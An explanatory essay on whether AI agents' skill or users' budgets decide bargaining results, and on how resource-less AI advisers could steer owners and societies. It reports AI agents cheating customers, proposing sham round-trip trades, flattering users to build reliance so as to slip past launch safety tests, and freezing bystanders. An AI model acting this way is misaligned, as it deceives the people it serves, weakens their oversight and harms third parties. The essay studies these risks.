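Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran in December 2025 among 69 of its employees, each with $100 to spend. Claude, the company's AI model, first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted to negotiate. Each employee's AI agent then posted listings, made offers and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the version whose trades the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

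There were four parallel versions of the market. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Anthropic compared the prices of the same items across all 782 deals:

| | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value | Share of mean price ($20.05) | Share of median price ($12) |
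|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | $2.68 more | 0.030 | 13% | 22% |
| Buying | $2.45 less | 0.015 | 12% | 20% |

The p-values imply 95 percent confidence intervals for Opus's advantage of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers, so Opus was probably better in both roles, but its advantage could be small or quite large. Anthropic also warns that the agents chose their own trading partners, so the estimates may be too high if Opus simply found better opportunities. In one pair of deals that avoids this problem, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $38 with Haiku and $65 with Opus.

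If a Haiku user pays the mean price and an Opus user pays $2.45 less, the Opus user can buy as much with $100 as the Haiku user can with $114. The better model is therefore worth about as much to a buyer as a 14 percent larger budget. That is a useful gain in cost-efficiency, but a Haiku user with $200 could still buy far more than an Opus user with $100.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but they had also named much higher asking prices in their interviews. After adjusting for this, the effect was about $1 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Buyers who did the same paid $0.56 more, a difference that could also easily be due to chance. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of models because employees chose their own instructions. Anthropic noted some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found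 that people's prompting strategies do affect their agents' results.

The employees barely noticed which model had represented them, and people who can't tell that their agent is worse have little reason to replace it. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's when they ranked them without knowing which model was which. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time, though a sample of 28 could easily miss a modest preference.

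### When a larger budget gets a worse price

Project Deal gave everyone the same budget, so it can't show the effect of a larger one. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) varied both budgets and models. Nine models bargained with one another over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a spending limit that ranged from 80 percent of that cost to 120 percent of the retail price.

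Buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, and the highest and lowest average discounts differed by nearly 9 percentage points. Agents with plenty of money tended to accept any price within their budget. Some revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. Part of the gap may arise because buyers who can't afford the retail price need a discount to buy at all. In haggling over a single item, a larger budget helps mainly when the buyer could not otherwise afford a price the seller would accept.

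The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. With GPT-3.5, a weak older model, as the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the discount by up to 14.9 points. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 points. Among six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the larger ones did better in both roles.

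Zhu and colleagues used negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, bargained against itself as their baseline. Replacing the buyer with a weaker model raised the average price by 1 to 2 percent, while replacing the seller lowered it by 7 to 14 percent. The percentage change in profit would be larger. If a product costs the seller $80 and would have sold for $100, a 14 percent lower price cuts the profit from $20 to $6. Project Deal found roughly equal effects for buyers and sellers, so the gap Zhu and colleagues found may depend on how they set up the negotiations.

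### A larger share or more to share

A skilled agent can take a larger share of a deal's value, or find a deal that is worth more to both sides. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) separated these two effects. Its agents bargained over the quantity and payment in a wholesale contract. The quantity determined how much profit the two sides could make together, and the payment divided it. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Both sides got nothing if they failed to agree, so they had the same disagreement point.

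The study compared 9,840 negotiations with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs using Bayes' rule after each offer. In the main set of negotiations, the models agreed 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the greatest possible joint profit. These negotiations took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium.

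Better models created more value. The strongest tier captured 98.9 percent of the possible profit and the weakest tier 91.0 percent. In the weakest tier, 19.2 percent of negotiations ended with one side accepting a loss, which never happened in the strongest.

Liang and Xu conclude that a model's capability creates value, while patience determines how that value is divided. Capability accounted for 66 percent of the variation in joint profit that their experimental factors explained, but only 8 percent of the explained variation in how the sides divided it. Together, the factors explained only 7 percent of the total variation in joint profit and 15 percent of the variation in its division. Each model in this comparison bargained against a copy of itself, so neither side could be more skilled than the other.

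A better test pairs a strong model with a weaker one. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bargained with the smaller GPT-5-mini, it got 65 percent of the profit as the seller and 52 percent as the buyer. The seller averaged $931 when GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, and $680 when the roles were reversed. These mixed pairs created about as much joint profit as pairs of identical models, so GPT-5.2 gained mainly at GPT-5-mini's expense.

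Capability was a less reliable guide to who got more when the models came from different companies. Liang and Xu paired three companies' strongest models with one another. Averaging each model's results against the other two gives these shares of the profit:

| | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 55% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 60% | 27% |

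Qwen3-Max was a weak seller, although it had captured nearly 99 percent of the possible joint profit when bargaining with itself. Knowing that a model makes deals with high joint profit therefore isn't enough to predict how much of that profit it will keep.

### Does leverage still predict the result?

An actor that loses little by waiting has leverage, because it can refuse offers that a rival in a hurry would have to accept. Liang and Xu told both agents how much value each side's profit would lose with every round of delay. An impatient side kept 40 percent of that value after one more round, and a patient side kept 90 percent.

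| | Buyer's share in theory | Buyer's actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient buyer, patient seller | 13% | 40% |
| Patient buyer, impatient seller | 91% | 71% |

Leverage correctly predicted who would do better, but its effect was smaller than theory implies. The difference between the two situations was 31 points instead of 78. This was still larger than the 17-point difference between GPT-5.2 buying from GPT-5-mini and selling to it.

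Users can choose how patient to tell an agent to be, regardless of how much a delay would actually hurt them. Liang and Xu found that choosing well increased the user's profit. But both agents in their experiment were given both sides' patience levels and had no reason to doubt them. A real opponent might not believe an agent that claimed it could wait indefinitely.

Weaker models sometimes ignored leverage altogether. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had four small OpenAI models bargain with themselves over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. In six versions of the negotiation, the instructions gave one or both sides a strong or weak position, meaning good alternatives and little time pressure, or the reverse. A strong seller should get a higher price than a seller who faces a strong buyer. The median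 prices, in thousands of dollars, were:

| | Strong seller | Strong buyer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 230.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 |

Only GPT-4.1-mini's prices moved in the right direction, and it also reached $232,500 when the seller was weak. With o4-mini, a strong buyer paid $235,000, which was the most it was willing to pay and about $9,000 more than a buyer facing a strong seller paid.

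Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's argument about outside options implies that ignoring a poor alternative isn't always a mistake. That could explain why a price stays the same, but not why it moves in the wrong direction.

Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which is too few to establish this. The more capable models in Liang and Xu's study did respond to leverage. Differences in setup might also explain some of the contrast between the two studies. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns that negotiation results can depend on the choice of model and how the test is set up, which makes studies hard to compare.

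Measures of leverage assume that actors recognize a strong position and use it. But GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six versions, so its usual price would have been a better predictor than an analysis of either side's alternatives.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Information about an opponent should be another source of leverage. A car dealer who knows that a buyer cares most about the warranty can offer a better one for a higher price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with negotiations over ten terms of a car sale. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities. A score of 0 meant a deal no better than walking away, and 1 meant the best possible deal for that agent.

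When neither side was informed, buyers averaged 0.650 and sellers 0.446. When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error of about 0.026, so it could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the expected gain.

These averages seem to cover only completed deals, and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 22 percent. If we count each failure as 0, informing the seller lowered the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31 and left the buyer's at about 0.56.

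The agents had understood the information, and their written reasoning often identified the other side's priorities correctly and early. But sellers tended to use this knowledge to give buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return. The first price anyone proposed was a much better predictor of the final price than how much either side cared about price. Requiring agents to name, before each offer, something they would give up and something they wanted in return did not make their deals more efficient. Cosentino and colleagues used Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

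Private information did prove profitable in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), which studies sellers who know more than their customers about what the customers need, as a mechanic does about a faulty car.

The sellers and customers were GPT-5.1 agents. Over repeated rounds, sellers lowered prices, customers came back, and sellers then often cheated them. The customers mostly looked at prices and did not punish the cheating enough to stop it. Cheating takes only one decision, whereas Cosentino's sellers had to coordinate concessions over many turns. This may be why only the cheating sellers profited.

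### Longer contests with newer models

Most of these experiments consisted of separate deals, so an agent could not use its gains in the next negotiation. In Project Deal, the stakes were also small, the traders were colleagues, and Anthropic has since replaced both models.

Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026), in *CoffeeBench*, ran longer contests with more recent models. Six AI-run firms, each starting with $7,000 in cash, grew, roasted or sold coffee for 90 simulated days. The model under test ran one of the two roasters, while copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. The averages over three runs for some of the models were:

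| Model running the roaster | Net income | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | $42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | $116 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | $156 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | $2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | $20 |
| Simple fixed rules | $3,163 | – |

Although the models started with equal cash, the best one more than tripled its money while the worst lost a little. The two leaders sold at higher prices, and Sonnet 5.5 also paid far less for its beans. These differences are much larger than those in Project Deal, partly because running a firm also involves planning production and stock. Sonnet 5.5 may also have benefited from trading with copies of itself.

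Sugiura and colleagues also gave both roasters a revenue target. GPT-6 Astra then proposed that the two firms sell goods back and forth at inflated prices, which would raise both firms' revenue without creating anything of value. Sonnet 5.5 always refused, but other models often accepted, so an agent's success at such a scheme depends on its partner as well as its own skill.

In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran an online business for a simulated year. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81 percent of its bargaining range with suppliers and Kimi K2.6 kept 60 percent, while accepting the first quote would have kept 50 percent. Results varied about four times as much between models as between the six types of supplier, although a model's rank could shift by up to 13 places depending on the supplier type. Experience did not seem to help much. When they bought an item again from the same honest supplier,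 16 of the 18 models paid more than a random reordering of their own past prices would imply.

An agent designed to learn can improve without more resources or a better model. In *TradeWar*, Kong, Yang and Hou (2026) simulated trade talks among six countries and scored the results with an index of economic health. Their agent kept notes on its opponents and on how past agreements had turned out. Over 20 games its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, compared with 65.2 for a version that did not carry lessons from one game to the next. How often an agent closed deals was a poor guide to its score. A simpler agent reached agreement 75 percent of the time but scored only 57.1, because an agreement may promise more goods than the exporter can deliver or otherwise harm the economy.

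*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that prices and trades in auctions with many LLM buyers and sellers were further from the competitive equilibrium than in auctions with people. The models also behaved very differently from one another. Competition should leave less room for bargaining skill, since a buyer who faces a high price can go elsewhere, but given these results, adding more traders may not remove the advantage of having a better model.

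### Can a budget buy skill?

Budget and skill are separate in these experiments because the researchers assigned the models. Outside the laboratory, a rich user can pay for a better agent or for more agents. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) defines the term in its title as the differences in power that may result from unequal access to agents and from differences in their quality and number. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that people with more resources might come to dominate others through their agents, but adds that agents could also reduce online platforms' power over users.

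So far, spending more has not reliably led to better bargaining. In *CoffeeBench*, Opus 5.5 cost nearly four times as much to run as Sonnet 5.5 and earned about a third as much. Liang and Xu found that letting GPT-5.2 reason for longer led to quicker agreements but did not change how the two sides divided the profit. A user with a modest budget and good information about which model to choose could therefore do better than a richer user who picks the most expensive one.

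Small advantages could matter more if agents can reinvest what they gain. A 14 percent advantage in every round of trading would compound into a nearly fourfold lead after ten rounds. *Diagon* (2026) describes a simulated labour market that could test this. At regular intervals, the market removes the poorest agent and adds a copy of the wealthiest, with the same model and skills.

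## Can an actor with few resources steer those who have them?

The agents in these bargaining experiments spent other people's money. In Project Deal, Claude decided what to offer for a broken bike, but the $100 belonged to an employee. If we measure power by resources, the employee has all of it and Claude has none. That measure seems reasonable as long as the agent buys what its user wants, but less so if the agent's habits determine what the user gets.

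By Dahl's definition, an adviser has power if a resource owner acts differently because of the advice. A defender of the resource measure can object that the owner can end this influence by dismissing the adviser, who cannot dismiss the owner, but the influence still counts as power under Dahl's definition. The owner has power too, because nothing happens without the owner's consent, so shares of influence, unlike shares of resources, need not add up to 100 percent.

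### Power through advice

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI system that can only talk. The person it advises follows its advice in a fraction ε of decisions and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. This fraction changes from round to round:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε).

Here η is how much a message adds to the person's reliance, for example by flattering them, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If ε is 0.2, η is 0.1 and δ is 0, the next ε is 0.28.

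Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power in this situation:

- It must not depend on a distribution over possible goals, because the person already has particular goals.
- It must measure the ability to change outcomes, not how good the outcomes happen to be.
- The adviser's power must be zero if its messages change nothing, and must equal that of an actor who decides directly if the person always obeys.
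- Subtraction must show how much the person has lost.

In his view, Turner's POWER fails the first two conditions. Empowerment fails the last, because a loss measured in bits doesn't show how much less the person can get of what they want.

Oberman then measures the two sides differently. The person's power is the value they can guarantee whatever the adviser says:

W = max over the person's plans of [min over the adviser's messages of the value to the person].

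The adviser's power is how much it can change what would have happened without it, for better or worse. The person needs to know what they can still secure if the adviser turns against them, while the adviser's power matters mainly as a threat. Oberman argues that a single measure of the person's power and the adviser's would either count the person's own resourcefulness as the adviser's power or leave out messages that have no immediate effect but close off options.

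Suppose a trustee controls a fund and makes one grant a week. Without advice, she would always choose a hospital. Her AI adviser owns nothing and always recommends a museum. If she follows its advice 47 percent of the time, hospitals get only 53 percent of the grants. The adviser's power over each grant is 0.47. Dahl's M is also 0.47, because the advice raises the museum's chance of getting the grant from 0 to 0.47. A forecaster who looked only at who controlled the fund would have expected every grant to go to a hospital.

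Oberman's main theorem explains how an adviser could reach that position. The adviser's reward is the user's approval, which rises by α for each unit of reliance. In every round it can give its most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance. The second choice costs c in approval now but raises approval later. It pays only if the adviser's discount factor is above

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

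In one of Oberman's examples, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, so γ* is about 0.91, below the adviser's actual discount factor of 0.95. One flattering message at the start adds 0.01 to the adviser's approval in every later round. In a session of 15 rounds, those gains are worth 0.097 after discounting, which is less than the 0.1 lost by flattering. In 16 rounds they are worth 0.102, so flattering is worthwhile. If the relationship never ends, the adviser's best plan is to flatter for 64 rounds and then stop, with reliance at 47 percent. A reward for approval is enough to make this the best plan, even if the adviser has no interest in museums.

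This makes a safety test at launch nearly useless. The trustee ignores the adviser at launch, so a tester would find no influence. Later, no single message moves her decisions by more than the current ε, but ε keeps growing. Oberman proves that no limit based only on the launch test, without regard to how long the relationship will last, can rule out a nearly total loss.

He finds that two other safeguards do better. A fixed cap on reliance protects most of what the person can guarantee, and wiping the adviser's memory every 15 rounds removes its incentive to flatter in this example. Neither reverses what has already happened. If the cap is 1 percent and the adviser recommends felling an ancient forest in every round, the forest has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 rounds.

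People in this model either obey or ignore the adviser. They never use its advice to make a better plan of their own, they don't trust it less when its advice is poor, and they have no other adviser. The theorem therefore shows that an adviser without assets could gain control this way, but not how often real advisers do.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI system can also reduce the influence of someone it isn't advising. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walked towards a goal and received a new one whenever they reached it. An assistant learned to help the user through training that didn't take the bystander into account.

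To measure the bystander's loss, the researchers estimated how many bits its next three actions carried about where things stood afterwards. (This is a version of empowerment based on how the bystander actually behaves, not on the best it could do.) They added this up over an episode, then compared the total with the total when the assistant acted at random:

loss = bystander's empowerment with a random assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant.

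They tested four kinds of assistant on 100 random layouts each. Some assistants learned to maximize the user's empowerment, and others learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. The bystander lost empowerment in this share of the layouts:

| What the assistant could do | Trained on user's empowerment | Trained on user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
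| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In others, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it would not have helped the user. The assistants that could freeze the bystander often did so when it came near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that assistants trained on the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as noise to remove.

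The 96 percent is striking, but the other rates are harder to interpret. The paper counts any loss, however small, so a rate near 50 percent could mean that assistants helped bystanders about as often as they hurt them. A random assistant that can freeze people will also presumably do so sometimes, so an assistant that never does will look good by comparison.

A count of reachable states would miss part of this loss. Suppose a lift takes a passenger up or down as she chooses, which gives her one bit of control. An assistant then starts to ignore her choice half the time and toss a coin instead. She can still reach both floors, so the count stays at two. But she now gets the floor she chose only 75 percent of the time, and her control falls to 0.19 bits. If the assistant always tossed the coin, the count would still be two, but she would have no control.

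Counting resources would not reveal the bystander's loss either, because the assistant takes nothing from the bystander. When the researchers trained assistants to value both people's empowerment equally, the bystander gained in 52 percent of the 106 layouts where it had previously lost, with no significant effect in the rest. The user's rewards fell. The simulated bystanders never adapted, but a real one might complain or buy their own assistant.

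### Changing an owner's mind

Oberman's trustee either obeys or ignores her adviser, but an adviser can also persuade a real owner. Christiano listed persuasion among the ways his strategy-stealing assumption could fail. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well current AI systems and skilled people persuade.

In four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

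The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, were each paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
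|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when limited. Its advantage therefore seems to come largely from volume, which is a form of cost-efficiency.

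In the fourth experiment, the persuaders tried to influence donations of money they did not own. Participants could give any part of their £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, after talking to an AI system or to canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

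These effects mostly faded. When the researchers recontacted participants from the first three experiments after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A new donation decision about four and a half months after the fourth experiment showed no clear effect from the AI or the human persuaders. One conversation is enough to influence a decision made that day, but probably not to control an owner for a year. An adviser who talks to the owner every day might manage that, but the study didn't test repeated conversations. Its participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers about low-stakes decisions.

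Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this kind of influence could go to different actors. Rich campaigns might buy the most persuasive systems, or cheap systems might help small charities compete with them. Companies that supply the systems could also gain influence by choosing which positions their models argue for, even if every user had equal access. In that case, the supplier would be the right actor to credit, rather than whoever has the money or uses the system.

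### Keeping ownership but losing influence

The same thing could happen to whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could gradually lose influence over their economies and states without any sudden takeover by AI. Governments now have a reason to listen to their citizens because states need their work. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have much less reason to listen.

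Suppose taxes on wages provide 80 percent of a government's revenue, so a general strike threatens most of its budget. If AI systems take over most of the work and taxes on wages fall to 10 percent of revenue, the same strike threatens an eighth as much. Citizens may still have their houses, savings and votes, but they have less leverage. AI could also give the state more influence over culture, which might make it harder for citizens to organize.

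For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. Many of these systems would be run by companies and governments, whose interests may match people's less well than they seem to. The wages and dividends that reassured Christiano about companies may not be enough, because if companies no longer need workers, only dividends remain, and those go to shareholders.

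Critics reply that the owners of capital will still be humans who know what their AI systems are doing and can replace those systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's effective control, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that people might be able to deal with problems as they emerge. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment*, an online post making the argument, wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption.

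The right to replace an adviser is worth less when switching costs more. If changing fund managers costs an investor $2 million, the current manager can divert almost that much before dismissal becomes worthwhile. Competition among advisers would lower this limit, but it would help less if the investor couldn't see what the manager had diverted, or if every available manager relied on the same AI model. Refusing advice can also become impractical if owners who check every decision fall behind rivals who don't.

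It would also matter whether everyone had an AI system that represented their interests. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter could not tell whether Kulveit and colleagues doubted that people would get such systems or thought that people would lose influence even with them. Wider access could solve the first problem, but it would not be enough to solve the second, because people would still have lost the leverage that came from their work.

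### Telling steering from serving

A researcher could change an adviser's recommendation at random and see whether the owner's decision changes. This measures how much the owner relies on the adviser, but an owner may rely just as heavily on a faithful adviser. If the trustee's adviser always recommended the hospital she prefers, every grant would go there. But if she relied on the advice as much as before, she could still guarantee only 53 percent of the grants, because her decisions would still shift if the advice changed.

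To separate the two cases, the researcher has to vary the owner's aims and the adviser's interests independently. Suppose some trustees want to fund hospitals and others museums, and each group is randomly assigned advisers who profit from one or the other. The share of grants going to hospitals might be:

| | Adviser profits from hospitals | Adviser profits from museums |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees who want hospitals | 95% | 55% |
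| Trustees who want museums | 45% | 5% |

In these invented results, changing the trustees' aims moves the share by 50 points and changing the advisers' interests moves it by 40. If the advisers only served the trustees, the advisers' interests would barely affect the share.

The researcher should record the trustees' aims before they meet their advisers, because advice can also change what people want. Oberman leaves such changes out of his model and judges the person's loss by their original goals. But someone who changes their mind after learning something true may not have lost anything. As a check, the researcher can have an independent adviser present the opposing case to the trustees, then ask whether they stand by their decision. Asking them again after a few months is a weaker check, since people forget good reasons as well as bad ones.

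Refusals are informative only if the owner of the resources has received advice worth refusing. A trustee might never overrule her adviser because it serves her well. To test her reliance, a researcher could occasionally insert a recommendation that conflicts with her recorded aims. If she rejects 90 percent of these in the first month and 53 percent a year later, her reliance has grown, even if every real recommendation was good. Her satisfaction with the adviser would not reveal this growth, because in Oberman's model approval rises with reliance.

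Researchers could track how closely policy follows public opinion on issues where citizens and the owners of AI companies disagree, though they can't randomly assign advisers to whole countries. If the argument about gradual disempowerment is right, policy will follow public opinion less closely as taxes on wages provide a smaller share of a state's revenue. Researchers could already compare states that rely on oil revenue with other states, although the two groups differ in many other ways.
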